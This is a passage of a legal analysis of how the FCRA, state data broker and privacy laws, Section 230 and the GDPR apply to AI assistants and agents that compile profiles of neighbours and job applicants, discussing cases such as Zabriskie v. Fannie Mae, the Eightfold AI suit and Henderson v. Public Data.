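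Fannie Mae buys mortgages from lenders and licenses a program, Desktop Underwriter, that lenders use to check whether a loan qualifies for purchase. The lender enters the borrower's details and imports reports from credit bureaus, and the program analyses them without any Fannie Mae employee taking part.

Richard and Kristin Zabriskie had sold their home in 2008 for less than they owed on it, with the lender's agreement. Fannie Mae would buy a new loan two years after such a sale, but not until seven years after a foreclosure. When the Zabriskies tried to refinance another mortgage, lenders ran Fannie Mae's software eight times, and three of the results wrongly reported a foreclosure. The credit bureaus had no standard code for a sale like theirs, and Fannie Mae had programmed the software to treat one ambiguous code as a foreclosure. Two lenders turned the couple down, even though Kristin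 Zabriskie had told them what had happened.

The trial court held that Fannie Mae was a consumer reporting agency. A jury awarded the Zabriskies $30,000, and the court added more than $650,000 for their lawyers' fees.

In January 2019 the Ninth Circuit reversed this by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that the lenders assembled the information, because they entered or imported it, paid the credit bureaus for it, and decided when to have it evaluated. Fannie Mae had only created, licensed and updated a tool, and in the majority's view the user of a tool, rather than its maker, performs the act. The court cited in support 2011 FTC staff guidance, under which a company that sells software for processing credit reports is not a consumer reporting agency.

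This reasoning is no longer part of the ruling, though lawyers for AI companies would like to rely on it. In October 2019 the court replaced its opinion with an amended one, in which the two judges assumed, without deciding, that Fannie Mae did assemble or evaluate consumer information. Fannie Mae still won because it lacked the necessary purpose. Citing *Kidd*, the majority held that a company must specifically intend to provide consumer reports to third parties, and Fannie Mae intended only to tell lenders which loans it would buy. It didn't matter that some lenders would inevitably use the results to decide whether to lend at all.

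Judge Robert Lasnik dissented from both opinions. He pointed out that the results were five or six pages long and covered the borrower's credit history, income and risk factors, far more than Fannie Mae needed to announce whether it would buy a loan. He also thought that Fannie Mae itself assembled the information. Lenders reached the program through Fannie Mae's network, the credit bureaus paid it a dollar for each report, and its licence described it as the lender's agent in obtaining credit data. Lasnik compared the program to a laser measuring device whose owner keeps it, takes the measurement and sends the customer a report. He added that the majority's rule left people like the Zabriskies without any remedy for a serious mistake.

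### When the agent chooses the sources

The tool argument applies poorly to an AI agent, even as the majority stated it in January 2019. The lenders chose which credit reports to import and paid for them, whereas a recruiter who asks an agent for everything about an applicant lets the agent decide what to collect. If assembling means bringing the information together, the recruiter does very little of the assembling.

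The FTC's guidance on software sellers is not much help to the provider either. As Lasnik noted, the staff letter behind it assumed that the seller would have no further connection with the information. An assistant provider, however, runs the agent on its own servers and usually keeps the conversation. The guidance fits self-hosted models much better, because their developers have no further connection with the information.

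However, Lasnik's dissent also contains an argument for the provider. He distinguished Fannie Mae from Google, which in his view doesn't act as the user's agent when running a search and has no interest in what the results show. Fannie Mae cared about the borrower's record because it might buy the loan, whereas an assistant provider has no stake in whether the applicant gets the job. But an assistant draws its own conclusions from what it finds, much as the program inferred the false foreclosure from a code when none of the credit reports mentioned one.

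Because the amended opinion depends on purpose, a general-purpose provider has a better defence in the Ninth Circuit than the discussion of tools would suggest. It can argue that it intends to answer questions of every kind, not to produce consumer reports. A company that sells an agent for researching job candidates can't plausibly argue this, since its customers pay for reports about candidates. The result would be odd for an applicant, because two employers could obtain nearly identical profiles of the applicant, but only the one that bought the specialised product would have to give the applicant a copy.

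### The suit against Eightfold AI

Eightfold AI, a California company, sells software that scores and ranks job applicants. On 20 January 2026, two applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, filed a class action against it in a California state court. *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations*, a note by the employment law firm Fisher Phillips, describes the case as possibly the first to claim that an AI tool can lead to a violation of the FCRA.

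The plaintiffs allege that Eightfold combines an applicant's CV with data from the employer, from sites such as LinkedIn and GitHub, and from its own records. Eightfold claims to have profiles of more than a billion people. Its software gives each applicant a score from 0 to 5 for how well they match the job. Outten & Golden quote Eightfold's privacy policy, which lists inferences about a person's attitudes, intelligence and aptitudes among the data the company uses. According to the complaint, employers typically look only at applicants with high scores, and some of the others are screened out before anyone reads their applications.

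Kistler has about 19 years of experience in product management. In December 2025 she applied for several jobs at PayPal, which uses Eightfold, and got no interviews. She claims that Eightfold compiled a consumer report without the notices, certifications and chance to correct errors that the FCRA requires. This claim doesn't require her to prove that the software was biased or that she would otherwise have got the job. She doesn't claim that her report contained a particular mistake, because she has never seen it.

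Eightfold denies this. The National Law Review quotes the company as saying its platform uses data "intentionally shared by candidates or provided by our customers". According to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026), the company argues in its motion to dismiss that it creates software which employers build into their own systems for internal use, and that the FCRA doesn't cover this.

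The dispute is partly about where the data come from. The law firm ZwillGen thinks a court could side with Eightfold if the employer supplied most of the information or if the software works as part of the employer's own decision-making. The complaint alleges only "upon information and belief" that Eightfold gathered Kistler's social media profiles and location data, so Eightfold could challenge this claim. With a web-searching assistant, there would be little dispute about the source, because the assistant is meant to find information that neither the applicant nor the employer supplied. Eightfold has a weaker position than the assistant's provider on how the information is meant to be used, because it sells its scores specifically for hiring.

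TechTarget's opinion piece *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* (2026) argues that a ruling for the plaintiffs would stretch developers' responsibility too far and that legislators should decide the matter. This is less convincing because the FCRA does not regulate a particular technology. Its definitions mention neither paper files nor computers, and the plaintiffs cite a speech from the 1970 debates that warned about "a stolid and unthinking machine" ruining people's reputations. The better objection to the plaintiffs' case is that the Act's drafters were thinking of companies that sold finished files, not of software that an employer operates.

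Eightfold moved the case to the federal court in San Francisco around the start of March and in April asked the judge to dismiss it. Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) described the case as being at the pleading stage on 29 April. Mills's *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (2026) still treated the main question as undecided on 1 October, and no later ruling on it is known.

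### The consumer bureau's withdrawn proposal

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that writes most FCRA rules, briefly held a view that supports the plaintiffs. In a 2024 circular on hiring, it said that if a company scored workers for employers using public data or data from other customers, it could be assembling or evaluating information. The Trump administration rescinded the circular in May 2025, as FindLaw notes. The complaint still quotes it, but a judge may give it little weight.

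In December 2024 the Bureau also proposed a rule on data brokers. A company that sold information about someone's credit history, credit score, debt payments or income would generally have become a consumer reporting agency, whatever the buyer wanted it for. The rule would also have covered names, addresses and similar details that credit bureaus collect for their reports and sell separately. Brokers could no longer have sold those details to someone who was only curious about a person.

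The proposal could have brought some private profiles under the FCRA, since an agent can estimate someone's income from their posts, as it did for one of Chen and colleagues' volunteers. A company that regularly sold such estimates might have been a consumer reporting agency even if all its customers bought them out of curiosity. It is less clear that the rule would have covered a chatbot that only occasionally estimates someone's income.

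The Bureau withdrew the proposal in May 2025, saying that new rules were not necessary or appropriate at that time. The statute didn't change, so the FTC and private plaintiffs can still argue that a particular broker is a consumer reporting agency. Other regulation of data brokers comes mostly from the states, some of which require brokers to register.

### What the user of a report must do

Anyone who obtains a consumer report needs a permissible purpose, such as hiring, lending, insurance or a transaction that the subject of the report started, like a tenancy application. Curiosity is not a permissible purpose, so if an assistant provider were a consumer reporting agency for its profiles, it would have to refuse a user who was only curious about a neighbour. A user who obtained the report by pretending to be a landlord could owe the neighbour at least $1,000.

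An employer has to do more. Before it orders a report, it must tell the applicant so in a separate document and get written permission. It must also certify to the agency that it has done this and won't use the report to discriminate unlawfully. If it wants to reject the applicant because of the report, it must first send a copy and a summary of the applicant's rights, so that the applicant can point out errors.

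After rejecting the applicant, the employer must send an adverse-action notice with the agency's name, a statement that the agency didn't make the decision, and instructions for getting a free copy of the report and disputing it. Landlords and lenders who turn someone down because of a report must send a similar notice, but they don't have to provide a copy of the report in advance.

If the assistant provider isn't an agency, there is no consumer report, and the recruitment firm owes the applicant none of this. But the firm may have no reliable way to find out. A wrong guess could have serious consequences, while asking the applicant's permission is easy, so a careful firm would follow the employer's rules anyway. It would still lack some of what it needs to do so, because the provider of an ordinary chatbot doesn't collect a certification or supply a summary of the applicant's rights, and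 the chatbot may give a different answer if the firm runs the search again to produce a copy.

### What an agency must do and may have to pay

A consumer reporting agency must follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy". The agency isn't liable for every mistake, but an agent that invents sources or attaches a namesake's conviction to an applicant would have difficulty meeting this standard. The agency must also leave out most adverse information more than seven years old, apart from criminal convictions. An agent would therefore have to establish the date of each debt or lawsuit it found, and web pages often omit these dates. Stricter rules apply when an agency reports public records, such as court judgments, to an employer.

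People can ask a consumer reporting agency what is in their file and where it came from. If they dispute something, the agency must investigate free of charge, normally within 30 days, and correct or delete what it can't verify. These duties are written for agencies that keep files. A provider that compiles each profile from live searches and then deletes it may have nothing to disclose or correct, and the next search could bring back the same error.

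For a willful violation, a person can claim either actual damages or between $100 and $1,000 without proving a financial loss. The court can add punitive damages and lawyers' fees. A class of 10,000 applicants could claim between $1 million and $10 million before any punitive damages. A negligent agency owes only actual damages and fees. California's statute on investigative consumer reports, which the Eightfold plaintiffs also invoke, allows each person $10,000 or their actual damages, whichever is greater.

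Willfulness includes recklessness, but an AI company has a good defense while the law is unsettled. In *Safeco Insurance Co. of America v. Burr* (2007), the US Supreme Court held that an insurer had not acted willfully when it misread an unclear part of the FCRA, partly because neither the appeals courts nor the FTC had issued guidance against that reading. Even if a court ruled that Eightfold is a consumer reporting agency, Eightfold could avoid the statutory damages by arguing that its reading of the law was reasonable. A company sued after such a ruling would find that argument harder to make.

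Plaintiffs in federal court must also show a concrete harm, as the Supreme Court held in *Spokeo v. Robins* (2016), a case about a profile that wrongly described Thomas Robins as married and well-off. *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) concerned a credit bureau that used only first and last names to match customers against a government list of suspected terrorists and drug traffickers. Of the 8,185 people in the class, only the 1,853 whose misleading reports had gone to another business could claim damages for the inaccuracy. An applicant whose false profile reached an employer would be in the same position as those 1,853, while someone whose profile stayed on the provider's servers probably would not.

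## American data broker laws, state privacy laws and immunity for online services

The Fair Credit Reporting Act doesn't protect a neighbour whose profile isn't a consumer report, but some states regulate companies that trade in personal information, whatever the buyer's purpose. California's rules are the most extensive. An assistant provider that was a data broker there would have to register with the state every year and delete people's records on request.

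### Whether an assistant provider is a data broker

Section 1798.99.80 of the California Civil Code defines a data broker as a business that "knowingly collects and sells to third ..." the personal information of consumers with whom it has no direct relationship. Companies are exempt to the extent that the Fair Credit Reporting Act covers them. The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), the state's general privacy statute, defines most of the terms used in this definition.

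A "business" is a company that operates for profit in California and meets one of three thresholds. It must have annual revenue above roughly $26.6 million; buy, sell or share the information of at least 100,000 consumers or households; or earn at least half its revenue from selling or sharing personal information. The companies behind the big chatbots easily meet the revenue threshold, while a hobbyist with a self-hosted model isn't a business.

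Collecting includes gathering or accessing information by any means, so an agent that opens a web page about the neighbour has probably collected something even if the provider keeps no database. The provider could argue that it doesn't do this "knowingly", since no employee knows whom the agent is looking up, but that argument is weak when the user's request names the neighbour and the provider built the agent to act on such requests.

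The neighbour may well have an account with the same chatbot. Under the January 2025 text of section 7601 of Title 11 of the California Code of Regulations, a person has a direct relationship with a company if they have intentionally used or asked about its products within the past three years. But the company is still a broker if it also sells information that it didn't collect directly from that person. According to Morrison Foerster's *Think You're Not a Data Broker?*, newer regulations more clearly capture businesses that add outside data to what their own customers have given them.

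The hardest element is "sells". The CCPA's definition of a sale includes making personal information available to a third party for money or other valuable consideration. On a literal reading, someone who pays for a monthly subscription and receives a neighbour's address has paid for that address.

The provider would answer that the subscription pays for software, and that the price is the same if the subscriber never looks anyone up. The flat price is a weak defence, because people-search sites also sell monthly subscriptions. The provider has a better defence in that those sites' customers pay for information about people, while most chatbot subscribers want help with writing or programming. However, the definition doesn't require that selling personal information be the company's main business. No court or regulator is known to have decided whether a chatbot subscription is a sale. The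 case that it is one is much stronger if the provider advertises its product for looking people up. It is weaker if the chatbot is free, because the neighbour would have to argue that the user gives attention or data in exchange.

When a company uses an AI agent to collect personal information, a contract can keep the agent's provider from being treated as selling that information to the company. The CCPA distinguishes third parties from "service providers", which handle information for a business under a written contract that restricts what else they may do with it. If the agent collects an applicant's details for a recruitment firm on those terms, its provider is acting as the firm's service provider.

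### Vermont, Oregon and Texas

Oregon, Texas and Vermont were the only other states that required data brokers to register when California's deletion platform opened, according to Leavitt's *California Launches DROP, a Free Data Broker Information Deletion Platform for Residents*.

Vermont's definition resembles California's but includes licensing as well as selling, which makes it harder for a provider to argue that its customers only get access. But it covers only information that a company has categorised or organised for dissemination to others. A broker's address file clearly qualifies, while a profile that an agent writes once for one user may not, even though the agent organises the facts before delivering them. BCLP's *The Delete Act* says that Vermont's law requires annual registration and disclosure but gives no right to deletion. Vermont also forbids anyone to acquire or use brokered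 information for stalking or harassment, so a user who does this is liable too.

Oregon's data broker law, like Vermont's, covers companies that collect and either sell or license organised personal data. The Texas law covers only businesses whose principal source of revenue is collecting, processing or transferring personal data that they didn't get directly from the people concerned. The provider of a general-purpose assistant would probably fall outside the Texas definition because it earns its money from software, but a start-up that sells only profiles of job candidates might be covered.

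Even then, the Texas statute excludes publicly available information, as well as inferences drawn only from several independent public sources, unless those inferences reveal sensitive data. These exclusions cover much of what an AI agent does when it researches someone. For example, the statute would not cover an agent that worked out a neighbour's commute from restaurant reviews and race results, unless the commute counted as sensitive data.

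### California's deletion platform

Until 2026, Californians who wanted data brokers to delete their records had to ask each one separately. Since 1 January, they have been able to send one request through the state's Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP). *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026), by CalPrivacy, the agency that runs the platform, reported more than 600 active brokers and more than 325,000 sign-ups in July.

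Brokers had to start processing the requests on 1 August. The platform sends them scrambled identifiers, which they compare with their own records. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *DROP Is Now Live*, a broker then has 45 days to delete the matching information, opt the person out of sales or establish that it has no match. It must check the platform again at least every 45 days. Pillsbury says a broker can also report a record as exempt but has to explain why.

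The deletion request doesn't expire. According to Kaamel's *California DROP Starts August 1 with Ongoing Deletion Duties*, brokers must tell their service providers and contractors to process the deletion, and must keep screening personal information they obtain later. Without this screening, a broker could delete an address and then buy it again.

Suppose an assistant copied the neighbour's address from a people-search site in May, and the site deletes it in August after a deletion request. The address is still in the user's chat history. The request doesn't cover that copy, because the assistant provider isn't a registered broker and usually isn't the broker's contractor. The neighbour can't easily ask for the copy to be deleted either, since they don't know it exists.

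An agent running a new search can fetch only what is still available, so each deletion removes one place where it might find the address. The agent may still find it in a county property record, the files of an unregistered company or a forgotten document. ChatGPT apparently got Novak's old address from a PDF of a public-records request, which data broker deletions would not have removed.

If the provider were itself a broker, it would have to keep its assistant from selling the information again. That would be difficult because the neighbour's request identifies them by details such as a date of birth, postcode and email address, while the user types a name and a street. The provider would have to match the two before every search, and a false match would block information about somebody else with the same name.

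The California Legislature's *SB 361* also requires data brokers to state in their annual registration whether they sold or shared consumers' data in the past year with certain recipients. LexBlog lists these as foreign actors, the federal government, other state governments, law enforcement in most cases, and developers of generative AI systems or models.

A people-search company that sells an AI developer access to its records would have to report that such a sale took place, but it needn't tell the neighbour which developer bought the data or whether the developer used them for training or for live searches. If an agent reads the company's free web pages, the company may not know that an AI developer was involved, and might truthfully report no sale.

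### Roles and thresholds in state privacy laws

The CCPA doesn't use the word "controller", but its definition of a business includes a company that, alone or jointly with others, determines the purposes and means of processing. About 20 other states have general privacy statutes, and most of them use "controller" and "processor" much as the GDPR does. Under Virginia's statute, for example, a company's role depends on the facts and context of the processing. The arguments about who chose the purpose of a search and who chose the sources could therefore arise in Virginia or California as well as in the EU.

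Virginia's privacy statute applies to companies that handle the data of at least 100,000 of the state's consumers a year, or 25,000 if they earn more than half their revenue from selling personal data. A small recruitment firm falls below both thresholds, and often below California's. Virginia also exempts purely personal or household activity, and a private user would fall far below the thresholds anyway. When a private user asks an assistant for a profile, the provider is therefore the only one of the two that the statutes can reach.

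Job applicants have fewer rights under Virginia's privacy law than under California's. Virginia's law doesn't count someone acting in an employment context as a consumer, and it exempts data that a company collects and uses to consider a person's application. California's law has covered applicants since 2023. An applicant in Los Angeles could ask a large employer for the information it had collected, including what an AI assistant had found, but an applicant in Virginia would have to rely on a different law.

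BCLP points out that California's general privacy law lets people make a company delete only the data it collected directly from them, which is why the state passed a separate act for data brokers. What an assistant finds about the neighbour on the web comes from other people, so if the provider isn't a data broker, the neighbour has no right under either statute to make it delete the profile.

### The exclusion for public information

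Unlike the GDPR, American privacy statutes mostly leave out information that is already public. As the digest of the California Legislature's *AB 1008* (2023) notes, the CCPA excludes publicly available information from its definition of personal information. It also excludes truthful, lawfully obtained information on a matter of public concern. (The bill itself became law in 2024 and made clear that personal information can exist inside an AI system capable of outputting it.)

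Under the CCPA, information is publicly available, and therefore exempt, if it comes lawfully from government records, or if the company has a reasonable basis to believe that the person or widely distributed media made it public. The same applies if the person told someone without restricting the audience and the recipient made it available. A house price in a county register is therefore exempt, and a half-marathon time on a running club's website very probably is too. A photograph that the neighbour shared only with friends is still covered, even if a friend reposted it.

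None of this depends on how many facts the agent compiles. The CCPA has no counterpart to the reasoning about compiled search results in *Google Spain*, and a profile made up entirely of public facts may contain no personal information as the statute defines it. The data broker law borrows the CCPA's definitions, so the same exclusion applies there.

The CCPA's definition of personal information includes inferences that a company draws to create a profile of someone's preferences, behaviour, abilities and similar characteristics. In a 2022 opinion, which isn't binding on courts, California's attorney general concluded that a company must disclose such inferences to the person who asks for them, even if it drew them from public records that it needn't disclose. On that view, the income bracket that an agent inferred for one of Chen and colleagues' volunteers would be personal information,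 even though it came from public posts.

The statute should also cover an agent's mistakes. If an agent attributes a namesake's conviction to an applicant, the conviction is in a government record, but the claim that the applicant committed the crime is not. California law therefore best covers what the agent adds to a profile, and is weakest on details it copies accurately from a public source, such as a home address.

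### Home addresses and Daniel's Law

New Jersey's Daniel's Law lets police officers, judges, prosecutors and their immediate families ask private businesses not to disclose their home addresses or unpublished telephone numbers, according to Bloomberg Law's *New Jersey Daniel's Law Ruled Constitutional in Free Speech Suit* (2026). The state passed the law after a disgruntled lawyer used people-search sites to find a federal judge's home and killed the judge's son, Daniel Anderl, there in 2020.

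Under Daniel's Law, a company normally has ten business days to comply after receiving a notice. It may not publish a protected person's address online "or otherwise make available" that address, and each violation can cost it $1,000. Liability doesn't depend on who determined the purpose of a search. If a judge notified an assistant provider and the assistant later gave the judge's address to a user, the provider would have made it available, even in a private chat and even if it had no record of the address before the user asked. The practical way to comply would be a filter that recognises protected people in the assistant's answers.

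A filter that fails occasionally may not be enough to avoid liability. On 12 August 2026, the New Jersey Supreme Court ruled that people can recover actual damages without proving that the company was careless or had any other particular state of mind, according to Klein Moynihan Turco.

That ruling may help get the statute struck down. FIRE's *Atlas Data Privacy Corp. v. We Inform, LLC* says that nearly 20,000 officers assigned their claims to a company, Atlas, which filed dozens of lawsuits. The defendants argued that the statute restricts speech because of its content. The federal trial court treated it as a privacy law instead, applied a less demanding test and let the cases proceed.

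The defendants appealed to the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for New Jersey. Before deciding the appeal, the Third Circuit had asked the state court what mental state the law requires for liability. Law360's *NJ Justices Signaled Likely End To Daniel's Law, Experts Say* reports that First Amendment experts think the law will probably be struck down, because the Third Circuit had hinted that imposing liability without fault could make it unconstitutional. No decision on its constitutionality was known by late October.

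On 27 October, a different federal appeals court, the Fourth Circuit, struck down West Virginia's version. According to *Court strikes down West Virginia law* (Smalley, 2026), the judges found that it restricted speech by subject matter and made data brokers liable in too many circumstances. West Virginia's law let officials sue a company without first notifying it. New Jersey's requires notice, so it could survive even if other courts follow the Fourth Circuit, but neither statute would protect an ordinary member of the public.

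State laws on doxxing (publishing someone's private details to expose them to harm) protect more people but mostly target the person who publishes. Illinois lets a victim sue an individual who intentionally publishes identifying information without consent, intends it to be used to harm or harass, and either knows that death, injury or stalking is reasonably likely or recklessly disregards that likelihood. The victim must also have suffered a serious consequence, such as significant distress or fear. California has a civil statute that requires similar intent.

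A user who posts an address during a feud and urges others to visit could be liable regardless of who compiled the profile, but a user who asks an assistant for an address and keeps it private has not published it. The provider would rarely have the necessary intent. When Grok gave out what seemed to be Dave Portnoy's address, the user had asked about a mailbox, and no one in the exchange appears to have wanted to cause harm.

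### Section 230 and *Henderson*

An American provider might also have a defence that doesn't depend on its role. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, protects online services from liability for what other people post. Its main provision bars treating a service as the publisher or speaker of information "provided by another information content provider". An information content provider is anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information.

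In *Russmedia*, the EU Court of Justice held that a marketplace could not use its hosting exemption against a GDPR claim. In the United States, Section 230 has no general exception for privacy claims, so a service's immunity depends on whether the information came from someone else.

The closest precedent, *Henderson v. The Source for Public Data, L.P.* (2022), concerns a company that compiled files on people. Judge Richardson wrote the opinion for a unanimous panel of the Fourth Circuit. According to the plaintiffs, Public Data bought or gathered court, voting, driving and licensing records, reorganised them and sold some 50 million searches and reports a year. For criminal cases, it replaced details in the records with its own brief summaries.

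One plaintiff, Robert McBride, applied for a job, and the employer ordered a report from Public Data. The report suggested that he had been convicted of every offence listed, although prosecutors had dropped several of the charges. He didn't get the job. He and two others sued under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, and the trial court dismissed all four claims because of Section 230.

The Fourth Circuit reversed, holding that Section 230 applies only if a claim depends on the improper content of what the company published. Two of the claims didn't treat Public Data as a publisher. One was that the company had refused to give people copies of their own files, which isn't publishing because publishing means communicating something to a third party. The other was that the company had failed to get certifications from employers and to send them a summary of applicants' rights.

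The other two claims concerned accuracy. The court asked whether Public Data had "materially contributed" to what made the report unlawful, a test that other appeals courts also use. Section 230 protects ordinary editorial work, which includes deciding whether to publish or withdraw something but not changing its substance. Richardson compared such changes to making a ransom note from letters cut out of a magazine, which isn't editing the magazine. On the facts alleged, the original records about McBride were accurate, and Public Data's omissions and summaries made them misleading.

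In *Fourth Circuit Takes a Wrecking Ball to Zeran and Section 230*, Goldman (2022) called the opinion terrible and said it seemingly overwrites core parts of *Zeran v. AOL*, a 1997 decision in which the same court read the immunity very broadly. His objection has some merit, because almost any edit changes the substance a little. It has less force for McBride's report, where the missing words showed that he hadn't been convicted.

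In July 2025, a federal court in California extended this reasoning to entire files in a case over claims that the data broker LiveRamp compiled and sold files on people. *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* (Goldman, 2026) quotes the court's conclusion that LiveRamp was itself the information content provider of those files. An assistant provider whose agent combines records into a profile has a similar problem, though LiveRamp allegedly maintained its files continuously, while an assistant may write one only when somebody asks.

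### Text that an assistant writes

No appeals court is known to have decided whether Section 230 covers a chatbot's answers. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (August 2026) treated it as a question of first impression. The best indication comes from two rulings that one federal judge in California issued on 24 March 2026 about fraudulent investment advertisements on Facebook.

In *Suddeth v. Meta*, the plaintiffs complained that Meta's algorithms had spread fraudsters' advertisements. The judge applied Section 230 because the fraudsters alone had chosen what to say. In *Bouck v. Meta*, the plaintiffs alleged that Meta's AI tools had written some of the text of fraudsters' advertisements and created images for them. The same judge refused to apply Section 230, reasoning that although the fraudsters had given the AI tool its theme, "that language is still the creation of Meta".

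Goldman (2026), in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, suggests that *Bouck* can be read to mean that Section 230 covers verbatim copies of a user's or a website's words but not new material. The ruling decided only that the plaintiffs could proceed on their allegations, and they lost in June because federal securities law barred their claims.

Providers can argue that a language model only rearranges what others have written. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot*, an article by a lawyer for one of the plaintiffs in the cases below, responds with law professor Eugene Volokh's point that people also make sentences out of words they have come across before, and nobody thinks that excuses them from liability for defamation. The providers' argument is weakest when a false statement appears in none of the pages the assistant read.

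The table applies *Henderson* and *Bouck* to the kinds of text an AI-written profile contains. The answers are predictions, since no court has yet considered such a profile.

| Text in the profile | Where the harmful part came from | Is the provider protected? |
|---|---|---|
| An address copied exactly from a people-search page | The people-search company | Probably |
| A summary of a court case that leaves out the acquittal | The assistant's summary | Probably not |
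| A namesake's conviction attached to the applicant | The assistant's matching | Probably not |
| An income bracket inferred from posts | The assistant's inference | Probably not |
| A rumour that the user typed in and the assistant repeated | The user | Probably, unless the assistant embellished it |

The first row matters most to someone in danger. An accurate home address can do more harm than a wrong guess about income, yet the provider has its best claim to immunity when the assistant copies the address unchanged. A court might still find that the provider contributed by searching for it. In the Accusearch case, a federal appeals court denied Section 230 protection to a seller of telephone records because it had paid researchers to obtain confidential records, but addresses on public websites aren't confidential in the same way.

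Section 230 also protects users, so someone who pastes a chatbot's false profile of a neighbour into a local forum could argue that another information content provider, the AI company, supplied the text. That argument gets stronger the more clearly the company is the author. The neighbour would answer that the user helped to create the profile by asking for it.

Courts have so far decided defamation claims over chatbot answers without relying on Section 230. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia court ruled for the company in May 2025. The person who received ChatGPT's false statement about Mark Walters hadn't believed it, OpenAI had warned users about errors, and Walters had no evidence that anyone at the company could have known the answer would probably be false.

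Google relied on that ruling when the activist Robby Starbuck sued it in Delaware over 22 statements by its AI products, including invented accusations of sexual assault and a fictitious criminal record. Judge Adams (2026), in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, refused to dismiss the case on 24 July. Walters lost after both sides had gathered evidence, but at this earlier stage Starbuck needed only to allege facts that could possibly support his claim. He had also written to Google's legal department twice before the AI made any of the 22 statements.

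Some of Starbuck's evidence was the chatbot's own output, which allegedly stated that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users and that Google had deliberately biased it against him. Google objected that he couldn't call the AI a habitual liar and also rely on its statements about itself. Adams agreed that the theory was sensational but wouldn't rule it out before seeing any evidence. Google did not raise Section 230 and accepted for the purposes of its motion that an AI's output can be defamatory, so the opinion doesn't settle either point.

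As a public figure, Starbuck must eventually prove that the people responsible at Google knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded the truth. A private neighbour or job applicant would usually have to prove only negligence, but would still have to find out what the assistant had written and show that somebody else had read it.

Section 230 may now save providers less money, even where it applies. On 10 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 is a defence against liability, not an immunity from being sued. In a Techdirt post, *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered*, Masnick (2026) argues that this removes the law's main benefit, which was to end weak cases as early as possible. A provider in California with a good defence might therefore have to go through more of a lawsuit before a court accepts it.

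## What the controller owes the person profiled

A neighbour in California may have no way to make a provider delete what its assistant wrote about them. The GDPR gives people a right to deletion and several other rights, but mainly against a controller. This section therefore treats the assistant provider as a controller in the private case and the recruitment firm as one in the company case, whether or not the provider shares that role.

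### A lawful ground for the search

A controller needs one of the six legal grounds in Article 6 before it uses anyone's data. The neighbour can't consent to a search they don't know about, and has no contract with the user or the provider that would require one. The GDPR also allows processing that is necessary for steps a person requests before entering a contract, but applying for a job isn't a request to be researched across the web. "Legitimate interests" is therefore the most likely ground in both cases.

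The Board's draft guidelines on scraping set out the three conditions for relying on legitimate interests, which apply to any processing on this ground. The controller or a third party must be pursuing a legitimate interest, the processing must be necessary for it, and the rights and interests of the person concerned must not override it.

A provider can rely on its user's reasons because a third party's interest counts. Someone about to pay a builder a large deposit has a good reason to look for court judgments against him. Curiosity about a neighbour is a weak reason, and the neighbour has a strong interest in keeping their address and debts out of a stranger's chat. The provider has to weigh these interests, usually without knowing why the user is asking. It could ask, but users can lie, so it would be more practical to weigh the interests in advance for each type of information. The assistant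 would then answer questions about someone's public work but not about a private individual's home or family.

Hardly any purpose requires everything about a person, so anyone who asks for "all you can" will struggle to meet the condition of necessity. In a 2017 opinion on data processing at work, the EU's data protection authorities said that an employer can't treat an applicant's social media profile as free to use just because it is public, and may collect only what is necessary and relevant to the job. The recruitment firm could comply by asking the agent to check the applicant's qualifications and published work on sites that the firm names. The provider can't narrow the search this way for the firm, because it doesn't know what the job requires.

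### Sensitive facts and sensitive guesses

Processing data about health, religion, political opinions or the other special categories requires an exception under Article 9 as well as a ground under Article 6. Article 9 also covers data that reveal such things indirectly. In a 2022 case from Lithuania, the CJEU held that publishing the name of a public official's partner counted as processing special category data because it could disclose the official's sexual orientation. In 2024 it treated orders for pharmacy medicines as health data even though the customer might have bought them for somebody else. An agent that guesses from an applicant's posts that she has depression has therefore probably processed health data, even if the guess is wrong.

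One exception covers data the person has "manifestly made public", such as a politician's party membership. It doesn't cover a relative's post about the neighbour's illness, because the neighbour didn't publish it. It is doubtful whether the exception covers a conclusion an agent draws from several public posts when none of them states it.

Search engines received more lenient treatment in *GC and Others*. The Board thinks this treatment can also be relevant to a company that incidentally picks up some sensitive data while scraping the web to train a model, provided the company takes measures against collecting and spreading such data. But an agent that looks for everything about one named person can hardly be said to find information about that person's illness incidentally.

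To comply, a provider could instruct the model not to infer sensitive traits and filter the draft before the user sees it. A filter would catch a sentence about diabetes more easily than a list of clinics and support groups that lets the user infer the same thing. The recruitment firm can keep such topics out of its request and delete any sensitive information it still receives, but it can't control which pages the agent opens unless the product lets it.

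### Telling the person

Under Article 14, a controller that obtains data from someone other than the person concerned must tell that person, within a month at most, who it is, why it is using the data, where it got the data and what rights they have. If it intends to disclose the data to somebody else, it must give this notice no later than the first disclosure. An assistant discloses the neighbour's profile to the user within minutes. Read literally, Article 14 would require the provider to contact the neighbour before the user saw the answer.

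Article 14(5)(b) excuses a controller from giving notice if doing so is impossible, would take disproportionate effort or would seriously impair the aims of the processing. The Board accepts that a company scraping large parts of the web may be unable to identify and reach everyone mentioned there. However, it warns controllers not to rely on this exception routinely unless they are processing data for archiving in the public interest, research or statistics. A provider would struggle to argue that it couldn't reach the neighbour if the profile included the neighbour's email address.

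A better argument against individual notices is that they can harm the user. A woman might use an assistant to check whether a violent former partner has moved to her town, and a message telling him that someone had looked him up could put her in danger. The provider could instead publish general information on its website, which Article 14(5)(b) already requires of a controller that doesn't notify people individually. But people who don't know that anyone has profiled them have no reason to read it.

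A Polish case suggests that notifying people individually leads some of them to object. The company Bisnode had copied the details of millions of business owners from public registers. It informed about 90,000 of them by email, and more than 12,000 objected. In 2019 the Polish data protection authority ordered Bisnode to inform those it hadn't contacted.

The recruitment firm can easily give notice because it is already in touch with the applicant. It can say in the job advertisement that it searches the web for information about applicants, then use its next email to the applicant to list the sources it used.

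### Accuracy

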